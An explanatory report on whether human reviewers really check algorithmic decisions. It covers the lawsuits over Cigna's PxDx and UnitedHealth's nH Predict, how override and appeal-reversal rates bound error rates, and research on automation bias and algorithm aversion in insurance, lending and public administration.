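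In its answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) also denies that PxDx is an algorithm, but admits using it to determine whether certain services are medically necessary. A fixed procedure for comparing codes is an algorithm in ordinary technical usage, although it is not artificial intelligence. The label matters less in this lawsuit than in debates about AI because the California statute at issue restricts who may deny care on medical grounds, whatever tools they use.

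### Kisting-Leung v. Cigna

Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California on 24 July 2023. Their current complaint, the *Third Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), alleges that Cigna's policies promised that a medical director would determine medical necessity, but that PxDx did so instead. The complaint cites ProPublica's article for both the 300,000 denials and the 1.2 seconds, so it is not an independent source for either figure.

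The main ruling so far is the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), dated 31 March. On a motion to dismiss, a judge generally assumes the plaintiffs' allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a breach of the law. On that basis, Judge Dale Drozd let two claims go ahead.

One claim is that Cigna breached its duties under ERISA, the federal law on employee benefit plans. Cigna argued that it had kept its promise that a medical director would make the decision, because its doctors used the PxDx algorithm. According to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025), Judge Drozd found that the plan's wording did not allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

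The other claim rests on California's rule that only a qualified clinician may deny care as medically unnecessary. Cigna again pointed out that its doctors approved or denied the claims. The judge answered that, if they spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each request, they allegedly could not even provide oversight. Review time matters most to the law here, because a doctor's signature may not make the decision her own if she had no time to reach one. The judge was reasoning from the allegation and did not find that the reviews averaged 1.2 seconds.

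Drozd dismissed a third claim, for unpaid benefits, because the plaintiffs had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. The plaintiffs later chose not to amend it, so the case is now more about how Cigna reached its decisions than whether each decision was wrong. They could in principle win even if a careful doctor would have denied many of the same insurance claims.

The judge considered evidence on one factual question, whether three of the six plaintiffs' insurance claims had gone through PxDx, and ruled for Cigna. A Cigna medical officer stated that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter to the patient and the provider, and that no such letter existed for these three plaintiffs. The plaintiffs offered no contrary evidence. The court therefore found no genuine dispute that the three patients' insurance claims had never gone through PxDx, and it removed those patients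 from the two surviving legal claims. One of them was Suzanne Kisting-Leung, for whom the case is named. Cigna had refused to pay for her ultrasound, but apparently through another process. Patients usually cannot see how an insurer reached a denial, so they can easily blame the wrong system.

The latest scheduling filing, the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), dates from 24 August and lists only two remaining plaintiffs. By then Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and lawyers had begun questioning its witnesses under oath. The parties agreed that Cigna's remaining corporate representative would testify on 13–15 October. They proposed a deadline of 29 October for the plaintiffs to ask the court to let them represent a wider class of patients, with arguments on that request continuing until March 2027. An earlier order set the trial for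 30 November 2027. A similar suit, *Snyder v. Cigna*, is under way in Connecticut, and the two cases share Cigna's witnesses.

### nH Predict and the length of a nursing stay

The main case against UnitedHealth concerns how closely reviewers had to follow a prediction, and it doesn't allege a review time comparable to the 1.2-second figure. The prediction comes from nH Predict, a program that estimates how long a patient will need to stay in a skilled nursing facility after leaving hospital. UnitedHealth acquired naviHealth, the company behind the program. The estate of Gene Lokken and other plaintiffs sued in Minnesota in November 2023. They allege that UnitedHealth used the program in place of doctors to cut off care for people in its Medicare Advantage plans, which are private alternatives to the US government's health insurance for older people.

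STAT, a health news outlet, reported that month that managers had set naviHealth's staff a target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted length. For a predicted stay of 16 days, 1% is less than four hours, so staff had almost no room to depart from the prediction if the target applied to each patient. If it applied to the average across patients, a case manager could have let one person stay longer if others left early. Either way, even a reviewer who read the whole record would have had a strong reason to choose the predicted date.

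UnitedHealth says that clinicians, not nH Predict, make its coverage decisions. In a dispute over evidence, the company argued that one of the plaintiffs' questions rested on the "faulty premise" that it used nH Predict to make coverage determinations. In its *Order* of 9 March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota said that this was an argument about the merits, which the parties could address later.

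The order also recounts the earlier rulings. In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed several state-law claims because federal law overrode them, but he let the plaintiffs continue with claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. UnitedHealth's coverage documents had stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions, and the contract claims depend on whether the company kept to that statement. Tunheim refused to let UnitedHealth seek reconsideration but clarified that the contract claims covered only breaches of those documents.

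In August 2025, UnitedHealth asked the court to first consider only whether nH Predict had replaced medical directors in the named plaintiffs' cases. The company could then have sought an early judgment on those few patients before handing over records about everyone else. The court refused, and in the March order it decided what the company had to produce for the wider case.

UnitedHealth must hand over documents, going back to 2017, on its policies for nursing facility claims and on how it trained staff to assess them. It must also disclose how nH Predict works, what savings it expected on post-hospital care when it bought naviHealth, and whether the program was meant to replace doctors' decisions. The order also covers performance evaluations, pay and discipline for care coordinators and for the medical directors who make recommendations about post-hospital care. These records should help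 establish whether the 1% target existed as reported and what happened to employees who missed it.

The court allowed UnitedHealth to withhold from the plaintiffs the program's source code, rules and data, along with the medical guidelines behind it. Because the company said that thousands of employees had been involved in notices ending coverage, the court ordered it to identify only the staff behind such notices for 300 patients. At the time of the order, no judge had certified a class or ruled on whether nH Predict made the decisions.

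### The Humana case and the Senate report

*Barrows v. Humana*, filed in Kentucky in 2023, makes a similar allegation about nH Predict against Humana, another large provider of Medicare Advantage plans. The case was still pending at the start of 2026, when *The High-Stakes Healthcare AI Battles To Watch In 2026* (Albarazi, 2026) listed it alongside the cases against Cigna and UnitedHealth.

*Refusal of Recovery*, an October 2024 report by the majority staff of the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, examined how Humana and UnitedHealth handled requests for post-acute care, meaning rehabilitation or nursing after a hospital stay. It reported that UnitedHealth's denial rate for these requests rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. Humana's 2022 denial rate for post-acute care was more than 16 times its rate for all requests.

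The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota cited the report in its March order, noting that UnitedHealth's denial rate more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The court cited the report to explain why older documents were relevant. It did not find that the program caused the increase.

There are three reasons to be cautious about that inference. UnitedHealth says it started using nH Predict on 1 July 2019, so a comparison of 2020 with 2022 includes no period before the program. Insurers also waived some approval requirements in 2020 because of the pandemic, which may make that year a poor baseline. The court also accepted evidence that naviHealth does not use nH Predict for inpatient rehabilitation facilities or long-term acute care hospitals, which are both part of post-acute care, so the program cannot explain a rise in denials there.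 The Senate figures are better evidence that UnitedHealth became stricter than that a particular program caused the change.

### What the companies' records could still show

For PxDx, the most useful record would be a log of when each doctor opened a batch, which patient files she looked at and when she submitted her decisions. The plaintiffs could then see how review times varied, and whether the doctors read a few files carefully or none at all. The log might also vindicate Cigna if it showed substantial reading time that the 1.2-second average left out.

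A second set of records would show overrides, meaning mismatched claims that a director decided to pay. ProPublica's figures count denials and do not show the number of overrides. If directors overrode almost none of several hundred thousand mismatches, either the list was almost never wrong or the directors were not catching its errors. An independent doctor could find out which by reading a random sample of the denied patients' full records. ProPublica reported that a US House committee asked Cigna in 2023 for related figures, including how many claims each director denied and how often Cigna reversed the denials on appeal.

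In the lawsuit over nH Predict, the plaintiffs could compare the predicted end of each stay with the day UnitedHealth stopped paying. Close agreement alone would not show whether a clinician had weighed the patient's condition. Patients who developed an infection or fell after the program made its prediction would provide better evidence. If their coverage also ended when predicted, it would be hard to argue that a clinician had considered their condition.

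The public may not see much of this evidence soon, because companies in US lawsuits commonly hand over documents under confidentiality orders, and the contents stay private unless someone files them with the court or uses them at trial. In the Cigna case, the plaintiffs' request to represent a wider class may be the first filing to quote the company's internal records at length, although Cigna can ask the judge to keep those passages sealed.

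## What override rates and appeal reversals can show

Most of the insurers' internal records are still confidential, so outsiders have to judge human review largely from two kinds of published figure. The override rate is the share of reviewed recommendations that reviewers change, and the reversal rate is the share of appealed denials that insurers reverse. A low override rate alone does not prove that nobody is really reviewing, nor does a high reversal rate alone prove that most denials are wrong, though critics often treat them as proof and either conclusion could be true in a given case.

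### What goes into an override rate

Suppose a model is wrong in a share *e* of its recommendations. The reviewer changes a share *d* of the wrong ones (her detection rate) and a share *f* of the correct ones (her false override rate). The errors she corrects make up *e* × *d* of all cases. The model is right in the remaining 1 − *e*, so her mistaken changes make up (1 − *e*) × *f*. Together these give:

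override rate = *e*·*d* + (1 − *e*)·*f*

Take 1,000 recommended denials, of which 50 are wrong. Reviewer A catches 40% of the wrong denials and mistakenly reverses 1% of the correct ones. Reviewer B does not read the files and reverses 3% of them at random. On average, their results would be as follows:

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong denials corrected | 20 | 1.5 |
| Correct denials reversed | 9.5 | 28.5 |
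| Total overrides | 29.5 | 30 |
| Errors left after review | 39.5 | 77 |

The override rates are almost identical, at 2.95% and 3%, but A corrects about 13 times as many errors. B leaves the insurer with more errors than the 50 it would have had with no reviewer. Most of the errors she adds are unwarranted approvals, so patients might still prefer her to the software alone.

A perfect reviewer would override 3% of decisions if the model were wrong 3% of the time. A reviewer who caught only a tenth of the errors, and made no mistaken changes, would also override 3% if the model were wrong 30% of the time. A low override rate can therefore mean that the model is good, that the reviewer is passive, or both. If both are true, the reviewer's passivity does little harm until the model gets worse.

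That suggests a way to tell A and B apart. If a faulty update raised the model's error rate from 5% to 15%, A's override rate would rise to 6.85%, while B's would stay at 3%. In general, the override rate rises with the error rate only if the reviewer is more likely to change a wrong recommendation than a correct one.

A low override rate also becomes more informative once someone has measured the error rate independently. Correcting an error requires an override, so the share of errors a reviewer catches (her detection rate) is at most the override rate divided by the error rate. If an audit finds that 5% of recommendations are wrong and reviewers change only 1%, they are catching at most a fifth of the errors. A company can measure the detection rate directly by adding seeded cases, files with a known wrong recommendation, to the reviewer's queue.

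A field experiment in real lending found a contrast similar to the one between A and B. In the experiment, described in *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025), some loan evaluators could see the main reasons behind an algorithm's recommendation. Lu said in an interview for ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) that seeing the reasons did not substantially increase how often evaluators disagreed with the algorithm, but made their overrides more selective and more effective. A lender that tracked only the override rate would have seen little change.

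### Override rates in lending

Lenders seldom publish their override rates. The most detailed figures come from the commercial bank that Harding and Vasconcelos studied, where a manager could change the scorecard's rating of a business customer. Their comparison of the scorecard's ratings with the managers' ratings implies that managers changed 16,923 of 37,449, or 45%. Managers moved 28% of all ratings towards higher risk and 17% towards lower risk.

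Those managers were clearly not passive, but the 45% is not comparable with the 3% in the example because it counts changes on a 15-point scale. A firm that moves from 9 to 10 may get its loan at either score, so probably far fewer loan decisions changed.

The bank's data also provide little evidence of whether the changes were right. Harding and Vasconcelos chose not to analyze defaults, partly because there were only 359 and partly because commercial lenders often renegotiate a loan before it fails. Even a full record of defaults would not show whether an individual rating was right, because a borrower whose risk a model correctly estimates at 5% may still default. An analyst would have to compare defaults across large groups of borrowers, including those whose ratings the managers had changed.

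A high override rate does not necessarily mean that managers judge each case individually. Harding and Vasconcelos trained a program on the bank's data, and it predicted the manager's final rating correctly about 96% of the time. Some firms appear in the data more than 50 times, which may have made them easier to predict. Still, if the figure is roughly right, many of the managers' changes followed regular patterns, and the bank could have built some of those into the scorecard.

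*How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2024) uses confidential regulatory data on nearly 9 million US mortgage applications from 2018 and 2019. Lenders had run each application through an automated underwriting system belonging to Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac or the Federal Housing Administration, the government-backed bodies that buy or insure most US mortgages. The system recommends whether to accept the loan, and the lender's underwriter makes the final decision. Lenders denied some loans the system recommended accepting and approved some it did not. They turned down applicants of every racial group compared more often than the system recommended.

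Many of those overrides may have had causes other than software mistakes. Bhutta and colleagues explain that a lender may find, after running the system, that it cannot verify the applicant's income or that the house is worth less than expected. In those cases, the recommendation was correct for the data the system had. Lenders also apply stricter standards of their own, called "overlays". An underwriter who rejects a borrower because of an overlay is following another rule, and may use no more judgment than the software did. People usually imagine human review as something closer to an underwriter approving a borrower the software rejected, after hearing a good explanation for an old missed payment.

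#### Supervisors who worry about high rates

US bank supervisors have traditionally worried more about too many overrides than too few. The FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2007), a chapter of its credit card manual, compares a high volume of overrides to having no cut-off score. If the scoring system predicts losses well and reflects the bank's appetite for risk, examiners should expect managers to override it only with considerable caution. The FDIC accepts a temporary rise in overrides when a bank changes systems, until staff are reasonably confident in the new one.

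Some bankers believe that examiners apply a numerical limit. Replying to a reader's question, BankersOnline, a US trade site, reported "word on the street" that examiners used a 10% guideline, at least at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. It added that the examination procedures contained no such rule. The figure is hearsay and may never have had official standing.

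Such a limit would be a poor test of review, because a reviewer could meet it without ever looking at a file. If the model is wrong 15% of the time, a reviewer who corrected every error would exceed the limit.

The FDIC is mainly concerned about unnecessary overrides (a high *f* in the formula). The ICO, which told companies in 2019 to flag reviewers who routinely agreed with the system, is mainly concerned about missed errors (a low *d*). A bank could satisfy both regulators by overriding selectively, but it could not demonstrate this with the override rate alone.

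### The Polish job centres

One of the best-documented cases of a very low override rate comes from public administration. In 2014, Poland began using a scoring system to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. *Poland*, an article by AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated decisions, reports that the system proposed a profile based on 24 pieces of data from registration and an interview at the job centre. The clerk could accept or refuse the proposal. About 30% of people ended up in the third profile, for those with the most serious difficulties, and local job centres offered them little.

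According to "early statistics" that AlgorithmWatch cites without naming their source, clerks overrode the result in just under 1 in 100 cases. AlgorithmWatch attributes this mostly to lack of time, and also to clerks' fear of repercussions if a supervisor later questioned a decision. The German research institute HIIG adds that the rules made it difficult to change a person's category.

The staff who used the system do not seem to have thought it was right 99% of the time. In an official evaluation, 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80% concluded that the system should change. Poland's Supreme Audit Office found it ineffective and capable of leading to discrimination. These findings do not measure the error rate, and a centre could want changes for other reasons, such as the time the interviews took. But if even 5% of the profiles were wrong, clerks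 who overrode fewer than 1% caught less than a fifth of the errors.

The clerks may have had more influence than the override rate suggests. During the interview, they had to match the jobseeker's open answer about the main obstacle to finding work to one of 22 options. A clerk who expected the system to assign the wrong profile could have chosen a different option and accepted the resulting score, with no override recorded. AlgorithmWatch reports that practice varied greatly between offices and that decisions might sometimes be adjusted to meet the jobseeker's expectations. The bank managers who could revise a firm's balance sheet before the scorecard ran had a similar opportunity.

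Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska conclude in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that profiling deprived unemployed people of a right of appeal. Without appeals, a wrong profile that the clerk accepted was unlikely to appear in any statistics. The government decided to abolish the system by December 2019, after the Constitutional Court ruled that parliament, not the government, should have specified which data the system used.

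### Appeals in Medicare Advantage

US health insurance has much better data on appeals. Medicare Advantage insurers must report to the government how many prior authorization requests they deny, how many of those denials people appeal, and how the appeals turn out. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), the insurers wholly or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024, or 7.7%. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of those denials, and the insurers wholly or partly overturned 80.7% of the denials they reconsidered.

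These appeals are only partly an outside check, because they go to the insurer that issued the denial. A second doctor there may repeat the first one's mistake, as happened at Cigna with Nick van Terheyden's vitamin D test.

The data also cover all denials, whether or not software was involved. So far, the government has collected the data for each contract, which usually covers several plans, without separating types of care. It is piloting more detailed reporting this year and expects to extend it to all plans in 2027.

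The 80.7% figure covers only denials that were appealed, so it does not show what share of all denials were wrong. A doctor's office is more likely to appeal if it expects to win, so the appealed denials are probably harder to justify than the rest. The appeal may also include new evidence. KFF notes that a reversal could mean that the insurer should have approved the original request, or that the request lacked the documents needed to support it. If a surgeon's office forgets to attach a scan and sends it with the appeal, the first reviewer may have decided correctly based on the file she had.

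Selection can also work the other way. A patient who is too ill to appeal, or who doesn't know she can, may have a stronger case than someone with a persistent relative and a helpful doctor.

The trend over time suggests that more denials would be overturned if more people appealed. The share of denials that people appealed rose from 7.5% in 2019 to 11.5% in 2024, yet insurers overturned more than eight in ten of the appealed denials every year. The reversal rate was 83.2% in 2022, according to KFF, and 81.7% in 2023, according to the American Hospital Association's *KFF* (2025). If people had appealed only the strongest cases in 2019, a rise of about half in the appeal rate should have added many weaker cases and lowered the reversal rate more than it did. The trend is better evidence about people who were already close to appealing than about the large majority who never appeal.

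Selection alone does not explain the differences between insurers either. Kaiser had the lowest appeal rate, at 1.6% of denials, and also the lowest reversal rate, at 51.0%. If fewer appeals always meant stronger cases, its reversal rate should have been the highest. Unlike most insurers, Kaiser generally runs its own hospitals and works with an affiliated medical group, so its doctors may know better what it will approve. At the other end of the range, Centene reversed 95.5% of the denials that people appealed. It also had the second-highest denial rate among the large insurers, which is consistent with a first review that turned down too much.

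Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, overturned only 28.7% of appealed denials in 2022. The comparison with private insurers is weak because traditional Medicare requires prior authorization for a much narrower set of services. Within that set, the rate varied widely by type of care. It was 63.9% for items such as wheelchairs and artificial limbs, and 26.3% for ambulance transport.

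### How far a reversal rate limits the error rate

The lowest and highest error rates that fit the figures can be calculated without knowing why people appeal. This calculation assumes for now that every denial the insurers overturned was wrong and every denial they upheld was right. In 2024, people appealed 11.5% of denials and insurers overturned 80.7% of those, which is 9.3% of all denials, or about 380,000. The overall error rate could therefore be anywhere from 9.3%, if every denial that nobody appealed was correct, to 97.8%, if all of them were wrong.

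| Assumed share of unappealed denials that were wrong | Implied share of all denials that were wrong |
|---|---|
| 0% | 9.3% |
| 10% | 18.1% |
| 80.7% (the same as appealed denials) | 80.7% |
| 100% | 97.8% |

More generally, if people appeal a share *a* of denials and the insurer overturns a share *v* of those, the error rate lies between *a*·*v* and *a*·*v* + (1 − *a*). A higher reversal rate raises both bounds, but only a higher appeal rate narrows the gap between them, which is 1 − *a*. In 2022, people appealed 50.4% of Cigna's Medicare Advantage denials, compared with an average of about 10%, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Medicare Advantage + prior authorizations*. Cigna's reversal rate that year would therefore have been much more informative than the industry's.

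The lower limit depends on what counts as a wrong denial. If half of the reversals in 2024 came from documents the first reviewer never received, only 4.6% of denials were demonstrably wrong on the original file. Counting every reversal is less fair to the reviewer, but that higher figure is still the relevant one for patients, who had to wait for care the insurer eventually approved.

The same calculation applies to the lawsuit over PxDx, Cigna's code-matching system. *AI lawsuits spread to health*, an Axios article on the original complaint, reported that Cigna overturned around 80% of appealed denials. Axios gave no source for this figure and did not specify whether it covered only PxDx denials. It also reported that a House committee chair had written to Cigna suggesting that the high rate of successful appeals meant policyholders were paying for care their insurance should have covered.

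That is a reasonable inference about people who would have won an appeal but did not file one. The 80% reversal rate does not show how many of them there were. ProPublica found that Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal. If both figures held for the 300,000 denials in two months of 2022, Cigna would have overturned 12,000, or 4%. The number of wrong denials could have been anywhere from 12,000 to 297,000. Since doctors in Cigna's network were not supposed to bill patients for the unpaid amount, a patient could easily have had a strong case and no reason to appeal.

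Appeals are more useful in combination with an override rate. For example, an insurer's reviewers might override 3% of the denials its software proposes and issue the rest, of which at least 9.3% are wrong, judged on the original files. Out of 1,000 proposed denials, they would override 30 and issue 970, of which at least 90 would be wrong. Even if all 30 overrides were corrections, the reviewers would have caught 30 of at least 120 errors, a detection rate of at most 25%. An insurer has both numbers for its own denials, although it would need to exclude reversals due to new documents.

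It could also ask an independent doctor to review a random sample of the denials that nobody appealed. If she read 200 such files from the 2024 Medicare Advantage denials and found 20 of them wrong, the error rate among unappealed denials would probably be between 6% and 15%, allowing for chance in the sample. Together with the overturned denials, that would put the overall error rate between about 15% and 23%, instead of between 9% and 98%.

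## Why reviewers defer to a machine's recommendation

An insurer that measures a low detection rate knows that its reviewers miss errors, but not why they miss them. Psychologists have studied this question for decades, at first mostly in simulated cockpits. Their early work suggests that people trust a reliable machine too much. In lending experiments, however, people who see a risk score often make too little use of it, and they seldom know when to rely on it.

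### Errors of omission and commission

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows the machine's recommendation even though the evidence in front of her contradicts it. In an error of omission, she fails to act because the machine gave no warning.

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students carry out a simulated flight task. Some students had a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions, and others had only the instruments. The instruments were always right, but the computer was only usually right. When the computer failed to flag a problem, students who relied on it were more likely to miss the problem than students who had no computer. When it recommended the wrong action, many followed the recommendation even though the instruments showed that it was wrong.

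A medical director makes an error of commission if she signs a recommended denial even though the patient's record shows that he needs the care. A clerk makes an error of omission if he pays a fraudulent claim because the fraud model didn't flag it.

Automation bias is harder to prove in an office than in a simulator. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that for many decisions it is difficult or even impossible to establish the unbiased answer. Skitka's team knew where the errors were because they had planted them. If a doctor agrees with a model about a borderline hip replacement, another doctor has to judge the case before anyone can call the agreement a mistake.

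Reviewers may also intervene in the wrong cases. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations. If the pattern held for loan or claims decisions, a reviewer would override a smaller share of the wrong recommendations than of the correct ones, and the company would get better results if she chose which files to override at random.

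### Complacency and rare errors

Complacency means that a person checks a system less because it is usually right. In a typical experiment, participants fly a simulated plane and manage its fuel while an automatic system monitors the gauges. Participants catch fewer of the system's failures when its reliability is constant than when it varies. In their review of this research, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency appears mainly when other tasks compete for a person's attention, that it affects experts as well as novices, and that practice alone does not cure it.

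Some complacency is a sensible use of time. Suppose a model is wrong in 1 of 100 cases and a proper check takes five minutes. If a reviewer checks every case and recognises every error, she spends more than eight hours for each error she finds. Her employer would probably not want her to spend that long over a $350 blood test, though the patient who has to pay for the test may well disagree.

People also miss rare things when no machine is advising them. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures, much as airport staff look for weapons in luggage. They missed a far larger share of the tools when 1% of the pictures contained a tool than when 50% did. One explanation is that people who rarely find anything stop looking sooner.

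If the same happens in file review, a better model could make the reviewer worse at catching errors. Suppose an update cuts a model's error rate from 10% to 1%, and the reviewer's detection rate falls from 50% to 20% because she so rarely finds a mistake. In every 1,000 files, she used to correct 50 errors and miss 50, and now she corrects 2 and misses 8. Customers are much better off, but the reviewer contributes very little. These detection rates are invented, and the real effect could be smaller or larger because reading a medical record differs from searching a picture.

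### Loan predictions with a risk score

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to a number seen first. In a classic experiment, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and then asked people what share of United Nations members were African countries. People guessed higher after the wheel had stopped on a high number. Unlike the wheel, a credit score contains real information, so a reviewer should move her own estimate towards it, but she may move too far or look only for facts that support it.

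The nearest test in lending comes from Green and Chen, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, published in 2019. They recruited 732 members of the public online. Each read profiles of 40 people who had borrowed through the company Lending Club in 2015, and estimated the chance that each would default, in steps of ten percentage points. The researchers knew who had in fact defaulted. They scored each estimate as

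1 − (*p* − *y*)²

where *p* is the estimated probability and *y* is 1 if the borrower defaulted and 0 if not. A perfect forecaster scores 1, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.75. Participants earned more for higher scores.

| What participants saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| Borrower's profile only | 0.757 |
| Profile and model's prediction, then the true outcome after each answer | 0.779 |
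| Profile and model's prediction | 0.802 |
| Profile first, then the model's prediction and a chance to revise | 0.813 |
| The model alone | 0.823 |

People who committed to an estimate before they saw the model's prediction did better than those who saw both together. Green and Chen attribute this to learning, although harm from anchoring would produce the same result. The first group's initial estimates had an average accuracy of 0.799, well above the 0.757 of people who never saw a prediction, and they improved sharply after the first case. In another group, the researchers pre-filled the answer form with the model's prediction, which should have strengthened any anchor, but accuracy did not differ significantly from that of people who simply saw the prediction.

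The experiment also isn't well suited to detecting harmful anchoring, because the model did better than the participants. Participants in groups that copied it more often tended to score higher. Harm from anchoring would show up only in cases where the model was badly wrong.

About 26% of the borrowers defaulted, so someone who entered 30% for all of them without reading any profiles would have scored about 0.806, slightly better than the people who had both the profile and the prediction. Much of the model's benefit may have come from showing participants how common default was, rather than from helping them tell one borrower from another.

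In four of the five loan groups that saw the model's predictions, people did not rely on the model more when it was more accurate. The exception was a group that also saw which features had pushed the prediction up or down. But in a parallel experiment on releasing defendants before trial, people who saw the same kind of explanation relied on the model less when it was more accurate, so these experiments don't establish that explanations solve the problem.

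A score can also change a person's decision without changing their estimate of the risk. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2021) ran an experiment on pretrial release and government home improvement loans with 2,140 members of the public. They separated participants' estimates of risk from their decisions. In the loans setting, participants who saw a risk score became more reluctant to lend at every level of perceived risk, which reduced government aid by 8.3%.

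Two officials might both believe that an applicant has a 20% chance of defaulting. One reached that estimate alone and approves the loan, because the programme exists to help people with low incomes repair their homes. The other sees a risk score on her screen, gives more weight to default and refuses. An auditor who checked only her risk estimate would find nothing wrong, but she has deferred to the model by letting its score change her priorities. This makes the programme stricter, though nobody in government decided that it should be.

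### The Joint Research Centre experiment

The largest of these lending experiments with professionals comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in banking or human resources in Italy and Germany to find out whether they would correct an AI that discriminated.

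The researchers first needed applicants whose behaviour they could measure. They had 528 members of the public add up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for work, and play a lending game. Each player received a loan of 100 points (worth €4.30), which grew to 300, and chose how much to repay. Players repaid 108 points on average.

The team then trained two kinds of model to predict who would perform or repay well. The "fair" models used age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" models also used gender and nationality, and they favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

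Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and picked one from each pair to hire or lend to. About a third of the professionals had no AI, a third had the fair AI and a third had the generic one. Both AIs gave each applicant an overall grade and a grade for each characteristic they used. The researchers told the generic group that relying on their AI might lead them to discriminate. They paid every professional according to how one of the chosen applicants had actually performed.

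The professionals hardly used the advice. Even when the AI graded one applicant two grades above the other, they chose the better-graded applicant only about 55% of the time, where tossing a coin would give 50%. The full report, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, shows what this cost them:

| | No AI | Fair AI | Generic AI |
|---|---|---|---|
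| Banking: points repaid by chosen applicants | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 |
| Banking: points if they had followed the AI | – | 114.9 | 119.8 |
| Hiring: sums done by chosen applicants | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Hiring: sums if they had followed the AI | – | 61.2 | 64.8 |

Without AI, the professionals did no better than if they had picked applicants at random, and having an AI did not improve their results.

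The weak influence still affected who got chosen. Across both sectors, professionals without AI favoured women, and this preference disappeared with the fair AI. According to the conference paper, professionals using the generic AI discriminated against women, although one passage of the full report describes only a smaller bias against men. The generic AI also made professionals less likely to choose Italians.

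#### Two summaries of one result

The Commission has published two summaries of this study that seem to contradict each other. EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024) reported that overseers "largely ignored AI advice". Ten months later, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) reported that overseers were just as likely to follow an AI programmed for fairness as one that was not. Someone who read only the 2025 summary could easily conclude that the professionals overseeing the AI approve whatever it recommends.

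The statements in the 2024 and 2025 summaries are both correct. The 2024 summary describes how often professionals followed the advice, which was only slightly more often than chance. The 2025 summary compares the two AIs, whose advice professionals followed at about the same rate. Professionals gave a little weight to the AIs' grades, and they gave no less weight to grades from the AI that discriminated.

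An average of 55% can also hide large differences between people. The average would be the same if one professional in ten always chose the applicant with the better grade and the other nine ignored the grade.

These professionals disagreed with the AI very often, so a regulator would have thought their override rate was healthy. But their review did little to prevent discrimination, because they were no more likely to reject the discriminatory advice than the rest.

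### Algorithm aversion

Gaudeul and colleagues concluded that they had observed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's recommendation even though it is more accurate than one's own judgment, and the results in the table fit that description. The researchers did not test their models on a separate set of applicants, and they acknowledge that their results may therefore overstate how well the models would work on new people, so the 10-point gap in banking might shrink in practice.

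The term "algorithm aversion" comes from a 2014 paper of that name by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey. They had people make forecasts and then choose whether to bet on their own judgment or on a statistical model. People who had watched the model make mistakes were less willing to bet on it, even when they had also seen it beat the human forecasters. They seemed to forgive a person's mistakes more easily than a model's.

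Similarly, in the 2019 loan experiment, the group that learned each borrower's true outcome did worse than the group that received the same predictions without outcomes. Green and Chen found that participants with feedback moved towards extreme answers, and the rate at which they predicted a 0% risk of default nearly tripled after the first loan. They also matched the model's prediction less often than any other group.

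A plausible reason is that a good risk score nearly always looks wrong in a single case. If a model gives a borrower a 30% chance of default, the prediction seems too high if she repays and far too low if she defaults. A loan officer who remembers individual customers may never look at a group large enough to correct that impression.

The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment received no feedback on whether they or the AI had chosen well, so experience of errors can't explain the result. In follow-up interviews with 13 volunteers, participants said they were better than AI at judging each case individually, and they doubted that it could assess an interview. They may be right about real interviews, but the interview score in the experiment came from a questionnaire. The professionals and the generic AI had the same six facts about each applicant, so the professionals had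 no private information that could have justified overruling it.

Some people distrust machines, but Lee and colleagues also cite evidence of algorithm appreciation, in which members of the public give more weight to advice from an algorithm than to equivalent advice from a person.

### What decides which tendency wins

No experiment has varied every factor that might affect whether people defer to a machine, so any explanation has to compare studies that differ in many ways. I think four of these differences explain much of the variation in how often people defer.

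The most important reason is probably that disagreeing takes more effort than agreeing. In the Joint Research Centre experiment, picking either applicant took one click, so ignoring the AI took no extra effort. A medical director who receives a batch of proposed denials can accept them all with one signature, but has to open a file and find a reason to override one. The same person could therefore easily ignore advice in the experiment and accept it at work.

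Reviewers' past experience with the system also affects how much they defer to it. A long run of correct recommendations encourages complacency, and a memorable mistake encourages aversion to the system. A reviewer who never learns how her cases turned out has little chance to correct either attitude. In claims review, she may hear only about the denials that patients appealed.

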